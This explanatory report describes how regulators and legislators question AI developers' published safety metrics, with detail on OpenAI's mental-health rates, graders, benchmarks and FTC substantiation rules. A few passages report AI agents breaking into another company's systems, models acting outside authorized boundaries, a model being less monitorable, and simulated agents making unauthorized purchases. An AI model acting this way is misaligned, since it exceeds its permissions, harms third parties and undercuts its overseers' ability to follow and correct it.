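# How regulators question AI developers' published safety metrics and claims

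## Published safety claims and the public bodies that question them

Companies that develop AI systems publish figures and assurances about how safe those systems are. Public bodies, from consumer-protection agencies to individual legislators, write to the companies to ask what the statements mean and what evidence supports them. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users of its chatbot, ChatGPT, show signs of a possible mental health emergency. An official could fairly ask which signs OpenAI counted and how it looked for them.

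Health Tech World, in *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025), described the 0.07 percent as covering mania, psychosis or suicidal thoughts. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 percent of users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. On Health Tech World's description, the two figures are inconsistent, because people planning suicide would normally count among those with suicidal thoughts, so the second figure should not exceed the first. OpenAI presumably defined its categories differently, but this can't be confirmed from the percentages alone. With 800 million weekly users, the lower figure is about 560,000 people and the higher one 1.2 million.

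Both estimates are safety claims, meaning public statements by a developer about how safe a system is or how the developer manages its risks. A safety claim expressed as a measured quantity is a safety metric.

The most technical claims appear in system cards, which developers publish with a new model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Safety frameworks are company policies on which dangerous capabilities a developer will look for and what it will do if a model has them. Blog posts announce new protections, often to a worried public. Developers also make safety claims in advertisements and investor documents, whose readers are deciding whether to buy or invest. A developer may word a claim carefully in a system card and loosely in an advertisement, so it helps if officials quote the exact sentence and name its source.

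### Four kinds of claim

Safety claims are measured rates, descriptions of safeguards, promises about future conduct, or general assurances, and each kind requires different questions.

A developer produces a measured rate, such as OpenAI's 0.07 percent, by counting something and dividing it by something else. In April 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of how well its Claude Mythos Preview model finds and exploits software flaws. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the cost from that assessment as under $50 per run at the low end. This figure is a cost rate and measures danger more than safety, but an official can question it in the same way, by asking how many runs cost that little and how many of those produced a working attack.

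A description of a safeguard shows that it exists, but not how well it works. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), a blog post of February 27, OpenAI reminded readers that parents receive safety notifications about their teenagers' use of ChatGPT, but that reminder does not show whether the notifications go out when they should. The same gap appears in OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, which covers a system that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI acknowledges that the system is sometimes wrong, and lets users wrongly treated as minors restore full access with a selfie. Teenagers wrongly treated as adults have little reason to complain, so those errors could easily go uncounted unless somebody asks for the figure.

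In its February post, OpenAI also promised to soon introduce a "trusted contact" feature, which would let adults name someone to be notified when the user may need support. It said it would share more about its new evaluation methods in the coming weeks. Such promises can be checked only later, and developers can change them in the meantime. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached their own red lines.

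In July 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI about its promise to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. Their letter, from the Office of Senator Schatz, asked what steps OpenAI would take to reach 20 percent or, failing that, what the actual percentage would be. OpenAI replied that it would uphold the promise, NDTV reported. To check that, an official would still need to know which computers count toward the 20 percent and over what period.

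General assurances, such as "safe for teenagers", are the hardest claims to test. In the February post OpenAI wrote that its ongoing safety work "continues to play an important role" in bringing ChatGPT's benefits to everyday people, and it's difficult to imagine a finding that would show this to be false. Regulators can usefully ask what the developer measured, built or promised that led it to write the sentence, even if the answer is nothing in particular.

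### The bodies that ask

Consumer-protection agencies police what companies tell their customers. The main one in the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has ordered several chatbot companies to supply information. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots*, the agency is asking how the companies measure, test and monitor for negative impacts before and after release. It is also asking how they use advertising and other representations to tell users and parents what the chatbots can do and what harm they might cause. With both sets of answers, FTC staff can compare what a company found with what it told the public.

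Online-safety regulators ask how a service meets a government's list of expectations, whether or not the company has made any safety claims. Australia's eSafety Commissioner has sent notices with such questions to AI companion services (chatbots that act as a friend or partner), including Character.AI, Chai, Chub and Nomi.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. The Act uses that term for models that can perform many kinds of task and that other companies can build into their products. A consumer agency would usually begin with the chatbot customers see, while the AI Office is concerned with the model that runs it.

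State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the US states, often write joint letters. On December 10, 2025, 42 attorneys general of states and territories wrote to 13 AI companies about chatbots and vulnerable users, according to HMP Global's *US state attorneys-general demand better AI safeguards* (2026). They asked for commitments by January 16, 2026. Any commitments the companies make will be further claims to check later. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have special powers over nonprofits such as OpenAI, according to The Star's *US attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies* (2025). In September 2025, they told the company that they had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety for children and teenagers.

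Legislators, unlike regulators, can't fine a developer or order it to change a product, and a developer has no legal duty to answer a letter from an individual member. Yet the letters look much like a regulator's, with numbered questions and a deadline. In December 2025, Republican and Democratic senators wrote to eight AI companies to ask for timely and consistent disclosures when they release models (Office of Senator Britt, *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies*, 2025). Two other senators asked nine companies what safety testing they do on companion products, in a letter about protecting older people (Office of Senator Kelly, *Kelly, Gillibrand Press AI Companies to Strengthen Protections for Seniors*).

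### Define, explain, show

An official can ask a developer to define a claim, explain the method behind it, or show the evidence for it. Letters between OpenAI and members of Congress in 2026 include examples of all three. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, led dozens of members in writing to OpenAI on August 10. OpenAI replied on August 31, and two days later Casar (2026) wrote back that the response was insufficient.

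A request for a definition establishes what will be counted. Casar asked how many times in the past year a model in use inside OpenAI had "acted outside its authorized boundary". OpenAI can't give a meaningful total until both sides agree what the boundary is and whether, say, forty attempts by one agent in one night count as one event or forty. Here the questioner has to supply part of the definition, or the developer will choose the reading that suits it.

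Officials can miss the chance to ask a developer to define its claims. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) sent OpenAI seven numbered questions on September 9. Some concerned the company's disclosure that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was "less monitorable", meaning that it is harder for people to follow what the model is doing and why. Blumenthal asked why OpenAI had released the model anyway, and what it had done to assess how certain technical changes affected oversight. He didn't ask how much less monitorable Astra was, compared with which model, or on what test. Without those details, it's hard to judge whether any reason OpenAI gives for the release is a good one.

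In requests for explanation, officials ask about a developer's methods. In the August letter, the Office of Representative Casar asked how OpenAI had monitored the agent involved in the break-in, and whether the level of monitoring was the same as in the rest of its pre-release testing. A year earlier, Republican senators Cassidy and Hawley had asked whether OpenAI has internal procedures to identify and track adverse events among ChatGPT users, and what information it collects after one. A company without such procedures may report few adverse events simply because it isn't looking for them.

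Asking a developer to show its evidence means asking for the underlying material. Casar asked for the agents' logs, but OpenAI pointed him to a conference talk, a blog post, technical reports from other companies, and investigations by METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups. He also wanted the task instructions and scoring incentives that OpenAI had given the models, and complained: "Both reports describe them; neither releases them." His letters give one side of a dispute, and Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* names him as the House sponsor of a bill to ban "superintelligent AI", so he is not a neutral judge of what would have been sufficient. His complaint still identifies precisely what was missing. Unless an official asks for evidence and explanation separately, a developer can answer a request for evidence with an explanation,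 and the reply will look complete.

In all three requests, the developer writes the answer. A tester instead runs the model and records what it does. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on one such effort, which found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents. An auditor examines a company's records and practices against a standard. On September 9, 2026, California enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*.

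*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan, describes a bill that senators were debating that month. The bill would let the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. Reuters considered the bill unlikely to become law.

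### How much developers publish

Officials can question published claims only where developers have made them. The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index is the most recent broad review of what developers disclose. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents on nine companies up to June 3 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the results.

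| Company | Safety framework published | Instructions and intended behavior published | Answered the survey | Grade for information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Both | Yes | B+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Intended behavior only | Yes | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Neither | Yes | B- |
| Meta | Yes | Neither | Yes | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | Some instructions | No | D |
| Z.ai | No | Neither | Yes | D |
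| Alibaba Cloud | No | Neither | No | D |
| DeepSeek | No | Neither | No | D- |
| Mistral | No | Neither | No | D- |

"Instructions" here means the system prompt, a standing text that a developer gives its model before any user types anything. "Intended behavior" means a document on how the model should act.

Even companies near the top of the index leave a lot out. The reviewers found that safety frameworks rarely contain quantitative thresholds, so outsiders are unsure what test result would trigger stronger protections. Almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. None had run a controlled trial to measure how much help from the models in the index increases a person's ability to cause serious harm.

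The letter grades are an imperfect measure of disclosure. The information-sharing grade also reflects a company's stance on AI legislation and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement against building superintelligence. Answering the institute's survey is itself one of the ten indicators, so a company that ignores it loses credit both for not responding and for the information it doesn't provide. Mistral, which releases models that anyone can download and modify, finished last overall and objected that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The columns on what each company has published are more reliable than the grades, but the institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume it is true.

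Disclosure may also be shrinking. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores how open developers are about their models each year, the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to change the original indicators, so some of the fall could come from harder questions.

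This unevenness is awkward for anyone who questions published claims, because the developers that disclose most also give officials the most to ask about. OpenAI was the only company in the Future of Life Institute's review to disclose how its external testing related to use of its models inside the company. The disclosure was unflattering because the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. An official can now ask OpenAI how long that period lasted and what the models did during it. The official would first have to ask the other eight companies whether outsiders tested the model before staff began using it.

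## What a safety metric must specify before it can be checked

The two ChatGPT figures that looked inconsistent in Health Tech World's description are compatible. In OpenAI's blog post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025), the 0.07 percent covers only possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI counts suicidal planning or intent separately, at 0.15 percent, so that figure can be larger.

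When a safety metric is a rate, the numerator is the number of times the developer found the event it was looking for, and the denominator is the number of users, conversations or replies it examined. An official also needs to know how the developer chose those cases, who or what judged them, and what the developer is comparing the result with. For each part of a metric, the table gives a question for the developer and an error that could go unnoticed if nobody asks it.

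| Part | Question for the developer | Error that could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What exactly had to happen for a case to count? | The developer and the official use one name for different things |
| Numerator | How many cases did you find, and does a user with ten alarming messages count once or ten times? | A percentage rests on a handful of cases, or repeated cases disappear |
| Denominator | Out of how many users, conversations or replies, and over what period? | A problem looks rare because most of the total was never at risk |
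| Sample | Did the cases come from real use or from a test, and how did you pick them? | Readers take a test score for the rate in everyday use |
| Grader | Who or what judged each case, and how often do experts agree with the judgment? | The grader's mistakes pass for the model's behavior |
| Comparison | Better than which model, and in percentage points or as a share of earlier failures? | A weak starting point exaggerates progress |
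| Uncertainty | What range of values would fit your data? | A chance difference passes for an improvement |
| Version and settings | Which model did you test, when, and with which instructions and safeguards? | The public uses a different product from the one tested |

OpenAI answered some of these questions in its October post and left others open.

### Users, messages and categories

OpenAI reported each problem as a share of weekly users and as a share of messages. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania among 0.07 percent of users and in 0.01 percent of messages. For suicide, the figures were 0.15 and 0.05 percent. For emotional reliance, meaning a potentially unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, they were 0.15 and 0.03 percent. The share of messages is lower in each case, probably because people in distress also use ChatGPT for other things. Both denominators are valid, but a developer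 could make a problem look rarer by reporting only the share of messages.

Users are the better denominator for an official who wants to know how many people are affected. But that number can grow even if the percentage stays the same. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and more than 900 million by February 2026. If the rate had stayed at 0.15 percent, the number of people affected would have grown from 1.2 million to 1.35 million.

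A metric must also specify the period it covers. Someone who shows these signs for one week and then recovers is counted in only one weekly figure, so the number of people who show them over a year is likely to be well above 1.2 million. How far above depends on how many people are counted in more than one week, which can't be worked out from a weekly rate.

OpenAI also used different definitions for its two suicide figures. It counted users who showed explicit indicators of potential planning or intent, but it counted messages with explicit or implicit indicators of ideation or intent, a broader category that includes thinking about suicide without planning it. Combining the two rates to work out how many alarming messages each of these users sends would therefore be meaningless. Adding the three user rates to get 0.37 percent would also be a mistake, because OpenAI notes that some people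 show signs of more than one problem.

A developer also decides which events to look for. A week after the post appeared, Georgetown Law (2025) published a critique by three former officials of US consumer-protection agencies. They objected that OpenAI hadn't explained why it chose these categories and left out others, such as substance abuse, or which standards its definitions follow. They also complained that it hadn't described its method in detail or promised regular updates, and they questioned how independent its clinicians were.

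The complaint about categories is slightly too strong, because OpenAI did give a reason for starting with psychosis and mania. It said they are relatively common emergencies and very intense when they happen, while its work on suicide already covered the most acute form of depression. It also said the clinicians it consulted had validated this focus. But this doesn't explain why it left out other categories. OpenAI doesn't respond to the criticism in its February and May 2026 posts on the same subject, and its September 2026 system card still uses the same three areas for simulated mental health conversations. An official concerned about drug use would have to ask OpenAI for a count, which may not exist.

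### How a detector distorts a rare rate

Nobody could read the messages of 800 million people, so OpenAI relies on a system that flags the conversations it wants to count. Any such detector makes two kinds of mistake: it misses some people who belong in the count and flags some who don't. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it catches. Specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone. If p is the true rate, then:

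apparent rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The part before the plus sign gives the correct flags, and the part after it gives the false ones.

As an invented example, let p be 0.15 percent, sensitivity 80 percent and specificity 99.9 percent. Of 800 million users, 1.2 million are true cases. The detector finds 960,000 of them and misses 240,000. It also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other 798.8 million users, or about 799,000 people. The total is about 1.76 million flags, an apparent rate of 0.22 percent, and about 45 percent of the flags are false. That share is high despite the low error rate among unaffected users because they far outnumber the true cases.

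Small changes in specificity then have large effects. At 99.8 percent specificity, the apparent rate would be 0.32 percent, with the same number of users in distress. If a developer published 0.15 percent as the raw share of users flagged, the true rate with the detector in the example would be about 0.06 percent, or half a million people. With the same sensitivity and no false flags, it would be about 0.19 percent, or 1.5 million.

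In a footnote, OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones, and says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough true cases. OpenAI doesn't give the sensitivity or specificity of its system, or say whether it corrected the published rates for false flags. An official should ask for all of this, and ask whether the accuracy figures apply to users or to messages.

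A detector that reads single messages has many chances to be wrong about each user. If it wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, someone who sends 100 harmless messages a week has about a 1 percent chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. That is more than six times the rate OpenAI reported for suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI may well apply a second check before it counts a user, but outsiders can't assume it does.

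OpenAI also warned that its estimates could change materially as its definitions and methods develop. If it publishes a lower rate next time, fewer users may be in distress, or the detector may be making fewer false flags. An official could distinguish between these explanations by asking OpenAI to run the new detector on a sample of conversations from the earlier period.

### Hard tests and graders who disagree

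The 91 percent in OpenAI's post comes from the company's test of two versions of its GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An automated grader rated the new version 91 percent compliant with OpenAI's desired behavior, and the earlier version 77 percent. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to draw bad replies, so the remaining 9 percent doesn't mean that ChatGPT fails 9 percent of suicidal users. OpenAI also cautions that error rates on these tests don't represent average use.

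*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. It suggests multiplying a model's failure rate on a test by how often such requests occur in real use. On one benchmark, an older Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8 percent of self-harm requests. Similar requests made up about 0.05 percent of a large collection of real chats. Multiplying the failure rate by this frequency gives roughly one unrefused self-harm request in every 90,000 queries. This assumes that real requests are about as hard to handle as those in the test, which is doubtful, but even a rough estimate requires both numbers.

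Developers increasingly use language models as graders because they can mark thousands of replies quickly, but someone still has to compare their marks with a human's. Yu and colleagues did so when they built a small test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress. Their grader matched an expert on 77 percent of 30 sampled replies. It mostly went wrong where the expert saw a meaning beyond the literal words, which is a worrying weakness in conversations about suicide. Because the sample was so small, the grader's true rate of agreement with that expert could plausibly be anywhere from 59 to 88 percent.

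Experts also disagree with one another about whether a reply is desirable. The psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 replies for OpenAI agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability.

Raw agreement overstates how reliable graders are, since they would sometimes agree by chance. Two clinicians who each approved 80 percent of replies at random would agree on 68 percent of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). To judge whether 71 to 77 percent is much better than chance, an official would need to know what share of replies the clinicians approved, which OpenAI doesn't report. The official should also ask who settled the disagreements. If clinicians differ on about a quarter of replies, a score of 91 percent shows how well the model follows OpenAI's guidelines, and some clinicians would presumably have scored it differently.

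### Relative and absolute change

The rise from 77 to 91 percent is an increase of 14 percentage points. It also means the model's failures fell by 61 percent, since the failure rate dropped from 23 to 9 percent and 14 divided by 23 is 0.61. Both descriptions are correct, but a developer announcing progress will probably prefer the 61 percent figure and a critic the 14-point one. It's best to ask for the two original rates, from which anyone can calculate both.

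Two figures in OpenAI's post are easy to confuse. On OpenAI's test for psychosis, mania and similar problems, compliance rose 65 percentage points, from 27 to 92 percent. OpenAI also estimates that undesired replies in difficult conversations of this kind fell by 65 percent in real use. The second figure is a relative change in a different sample, and the match is a coincidence.

OpenAI's headline claim is that undesired replies fell by 65 to 80 percent, but the company doesn't give the starting rates. A 65 percent fall could take failures from 20 percent of replies to 7 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent. That difference is large when more than a million people a week have such conversations. OpenAI also counts any reply that doesn't fully comply with its guidelines, so a clumsy reply and a dangerous one may count the same. This is common in safety testing: Yu and colleagues found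 that 79 percent of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 distinguish between levels of severity.

The post also uses two different baselines. The 65 to 80 percent figure is relative to the version of GPT-5 released on August 15, 2025. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, and found 39 percent fewer undesired replies on mental health, 42 percent fewer on emotional reliance, and 52 percent fewer on self-harm and suicide.

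The clinicians' results may be a valid check on the headline claim, showing that experts saw a smaller improvement than OpenAI's software did. But both sets of figures could be accurate if the August version of GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o. OpenAI could settle the question by asking the clinicians to rate replies from the August version too.

OpenAI links the 65 percent reduction for suicide and self-harm to additional safeguards as well as the improved model. An official can't tell from this how much of the reduction would remain in another company's app that uses the same model without ChatGPT's safeguards.

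### The same models, scored again

On the day of the blog post, OpenAI also published detailed test scores in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Sixteen days later, it published scores for the same two versions, under the same category names, in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). The table gives the percentage of replies in which the grader found no content that OpenAI's policies forbid.

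| Category | August version, as reported Oct. 27 | August version, as reported Nov. 12 | October version, as reported Oct. 27 | October version, as reported Nov. 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm: intent | 87.4 | 89.3 | 93.3 | 89.3 |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5 | 85.8 | 89.0 | 94.3 |
| Mental health | 27.3 | 25.1 | 92.6 | 94.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7 | 68.8 | 97.6 | 98.6 |

In the first category, the improvement that OpenAI reported in October had disappeared by November. On emotional reliance, the August version's score rose 18 points, although it was supposedly the same model. OpenAI doesn't explain these differences, but it had warned in October that the newer tests could evolve, so it may have changed the test conversations or the grader. The 77 and 91 percent from the blog post don't match the self-harm scores in either document, so they presumably come from another test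 or a stricter standard. An official who asked only for "the self-harm score" could receive any of these numbers.

A margin of error covers only part of the uncertainty in a score. With 1,000 independent conversations, a score of 91 percent has a margin of about 2 points either way, so chance in the choice of conversations can't explain a 14-point rise. But the margin assumes that the test and the grader stay the same. Many researchers don't report even a margin of error. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks in which only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Larger samples are needed to check very low rates, such as the hallucination rate of under one in 100,000 that the healthcare software company Pieces advertised.

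OpenAI's November document also reports two conflicting mental health results for GPT-5.1 Instant. The new model scored 88.3 percent on the mental health test, below the 94.4 percent of the model it replaced, but early measurements among real users suggested a slight improvement. OpenAI cautioned that these measurements had "wide error bars" because bad replies are rare and the trial was fairly small. A regulator who received only one result would have no reason to suspect that a conflicting one existed.

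### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI's earlier tests judged the last reply in a fixed conversation. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) adds tests in which a simulated user keeps talking and reacts to what the model writes. This is more realistic because some problems develop only over a long exchange. Yu and colleagues found that 68 percent of safety benchmarks still rely on single exchanges.

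The new measure is hard to interpret, however. OpenAI writes that it checks whether any reply in a conversation breaks its policies, but then defines the score as the share of replies that don't. If a model holds 100 conversations of 20 replies each, and ten of the conversations contain one reply that breaks the policies, then 90 percent of conversations follow the policies, but 99.5 percent of replies do. Regulators should ask OpenAI which figure it reports, since the same model could look either worrying or nearly perfect.

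The April card also shows how a grader can distort a score. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8 percent on hateful content, down from 94.3 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI investigated and attributed the low score to requests to translate hateful text, a use its policies allow. Graders presumably also make mistakes that raise a score, and a developer has less reason to look for those.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced updates to help ChatGPT notice risks that build up gradually. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that "safe-response performance" in long conversations improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, it improved by 39 and 52 percent respectively. OpenAI didn't give the starting scores or the number of test conversations, or say whether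 the improvements were relative or in percentage points.

An improvement of 50 percent could mean that a test score rose from 20 to 30 percent, which removes an eighth of the failures, or from 60 to 90 percent, which removes three-quarters. If OpenAI meant percentage points, it could also mean a rise from 40 to 90 percent. The October post gave both test scores, so OpenAI's claims have become harder to check in this respect.

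OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses a "safe completion rate" as its main measure. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. It also warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. OpenAI's shorter *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" without giving a figure. An official who reads such a claim should ask which test it is based on.

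In October 2025, Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* expressed hope that OpenAI would publish updated figures within six months or a year, to show whether the harms it tracks had become less common. Neither the February nor the May post updated the 0.07 and 0.15 percent figures. Better test scores can't replace updated figures, because they measure how the model replies to people in distress, not how many such people there are.

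### Versions and settings

The Astra card also shows why test settings matter. OpenAI tested its models in simulated offices, where they could do harm by, for example, making a purchase without permission. GPT-5.6 Sol produced an unwanted outcome in 18.8 percent of tests and Astra in 3.4 percent. OpenAI then repeated the tests with a standing instruction about when to ask the user for approval, and the rates fell to 8.0 percent for Sol and 3.0 percent for Astra. Sol's rate was more than five times Astra's without the instruction and less than three times Astra's with it. Users get the instruction by default, so an official interested in what customers experience should use the second comparison.

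Settings can also differ between tests in one document. OpenAI ran its main safety tests on Astra without the safeguards used in ChatGPT, but turned on teen protections when testing how the model behaves with under-18s. Both choices are defensible, because testing without safeguards shows what could happen if they failed, and testing with them is closer to what teenagers will encounter. But regulators shouldn't compare the two sets of results directly.

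Yu and colleagues recommend that testers record the date of access, the exact instructions given to the model, the version of the grader and the scoring rules. An official can ask for the same details and should keep a dated copy of the answer. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests, which it had published 19 days earlier, because it had misconfigured the tests. It noted the correction in a change log, but anyone who had copied the original scores would still have the wrong ones.

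### Whether a test measures what its name says

A developer could answer every question in the first table and still mislead people if the test's name implies that it measures more than it does. Researchers call this the problem of construct validity. The construct is the quality a test is supposed to measure, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests, and the test is valid if differences in that quality cause the differences in scores.

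In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined four sets of test questions that seem to measure this tendency. On three of them, almost every model passed almost every question, with average pass rates between 92 and 94 percent, so these sets do little to distinguish current models. The researchers therefore concentrated on the fourth, HarmBench, where the average pass rate was 67 percent. They used results from 81 models on 398 questions.

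If HarmBench measures a single tendency to refuse, a model that does well on one type of request should do correspondingly well on the others, after adjusting for difficulty. The researchers tested this by hiding a fifth of the results and predicting them from the rest. When they assumed a single tendency, their lowest prediction error was 0.322. The error fell to 0.258 when they assumed three separate tendencies, for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. A model's record on one type of request is therefore an imperfect guide to how it handles another.

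The mix of questions behind a safety score would matter to a regulator. HarmBench, as the researchers used it, has 100 copyright questions and 99 questions set in longer scenarios. A hypothetical model that fails all the copyright questions and no others would score 75 percent, and so would one that fails only the scenario questions. But the first model would reproduce song lyrics, while the second might help with a chemical weapon if the user sets the request in a long enough story.

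Stewart and colleagues also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. On a handful of questions, models with the same overall ability to refuse did better or worse depending on which company built them. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers matched the models on the narrower type of question. This suggests that the overall score was mixing several things, though the researchers don't rule out real differences between the companies. Their results apply to the 81 models studied, many closely related, and another group could produce a different pattern.

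A test may measure something other than the property it is meant to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a comparison of 56 benchmarks, found that one accuracy score from a well-known bias test ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. A developer could raise that score by making its model better at reasoning, and then report that the model had become less biased.

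Officials should examine the names of OpenAI's categories just as closely. In the 2025 system cards, a high score for "mental health" means the grader found little forbidden content in the replies. A bland reply that changes the subject might pass, although few clinicians would call it good care. An official can ask OpenAI for examples of replies that barely passed and show them to a clinician who doesn't work for the company.

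## What evidence a published safety claim needs

A developer can define a safety metric precisely and still have too little evidence for the result it reports. US consumer law has long dealt with this problem in advertisements for ordinary products. The FTC's policy statement on substantiation (1984) requires companies to have a "reasonable basis" for every objective claim before they publish it. A claim is objective if evidence could show it to be right or wrong, so the requirement covers an error rate but not a description such as "a delight to use".

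The FTC reasons that a company making an objective claim also implies that it has good grounds for the claim. Customers would rely less on an advertised error rate of 1 percent if they knew the company had guessed it. A company therefore breaks the law by publishing a claim without a reasonable basis, even if the claim turns out to be true. The FTC can also accuse a company of making a false claim, but then it has to show that the claim is false.

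Officials can borrow this approach by asking what evidence a developer had on the day it published a safety claim. Whether a test report existed on that date is much harder for a developer to dispute than whether its chatbot is safe.

### How much evidence is enough

The FTC requires a company to have at least the evidence its advertisement refers to, as in "tests prove" or "doctors recommend." In an October 2025 post, OpenAI reported that clinicians had found fewer undesired replies from its new model. Under the FTC's standard, OpenAI would need the clinicians' ratings to support that claim, and scores from an automated grader would not be enough.

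When an advertisement doesn't suggest any particular level of evidence, the FTC weighs six factors to decide how much evidence the claim needs. The table shows how they apply to an invented claim, "our chatbot responds safely to suicidal users".

| Factor | How it might apply | Likely effect on the evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | Users can't easily check it for themselves | More |
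| Product | People may use the chatbot alone and in distress | More |
| Consequences if the claim is false | Someone who relied on it could die | More |
| Benefits if the claim is true | People could choose a safer chatbot | Less, if a strict standard would deter accurate claims |
| Cost of the evidence | Automated tests are cheap and clinicians' time is expensive | Less, for the most expensive studies |
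| What experts consider reasonable | Clinicians often disagree about whether a reply is good | Unclear |

The FTC doesn't say how much weight each factor gets, so a developer could emphasize the cost while a regulator emphasizes the possible deaths. In this example, the regulator would have the better argument, because a large developer can afford a few hundred hours of clinicians' time and that expense is small compared with the harm a false claim could do.

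The FTC is more specific about health benefits and safety features. Its *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* requires scientific evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate. The notice draws on older cases about products such as car brakes and pomegranate juice. A parental control is presumably a safety feature too. The requirement for accepted methods is awkward for AI developers because their testing methods are new and change every few months.

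A developer that publishes a safety claim without evidence can't fix that by running the test afterward. But the FTC may consider later evidence when it decides whether to bring a case, whether the company's earlier evidence was adequate, and how broad an order should be. If the charge is that the claim is false, rather than unsupported, the date of the evidence doesn't matter.

OpenAI's two sets of scores from autumn 2025 show why the date can matter. In October, the company reported an improvement on self-harm intent that its November scores no longer showed. The November result doesn't prove that OpenAI lacked a reasonable basis for its claim in October. But if OpenAI had repeated the claim in December, it would have had to explain why it preferred the older result.

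### Implied claims and puffery

A company must also have evidence for claims that it only implies. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) judges an advertisement by the overall impression it leaves on a reasonable customer. If a reasonable customer could understand it in two ways and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. Accurate details further down may not correct a misleading headline, because many people read only the headline. A developer that announces "65 percent fewer unsafe replies" in large type can't rely on a footnote about difficult test conversations to correct a false impression.

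When a company aims its marketing at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claims. Teenagers may take an assurance more literally than adults, and doctors should notice qualifications that patients would miss.

Puffery is praise so exaggerated or vague that ordinary customers don't take it seriously, and the FTC generally leaves it alone. Whether a phrase counts as puffery depends on context. In one case, a company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" and argued that this was puffery. The FTC disagreed, because the company had surrounded the phrase with grossly exaggerated claims, and "miracle" would make people more likely to believe those claims.

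OpenAI's statement that its safety work "continues to play an important role" is probably puffery. Its description of GPT-6 Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" is different, because a reader would reasonably assume that OpenAI had compared Astra with another model and found a sizable difference. An official could ask OpenAI for a figure even though the description doesn't include one.

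A false claim must also be material, meaning it is likely to affect what customers choose or do. Regulators should find this easy to show for safety claims. The FTC presumes that express claims are material and also treats claims as material if they significantly involve health or safety.

### Pieces and its hallucination rate

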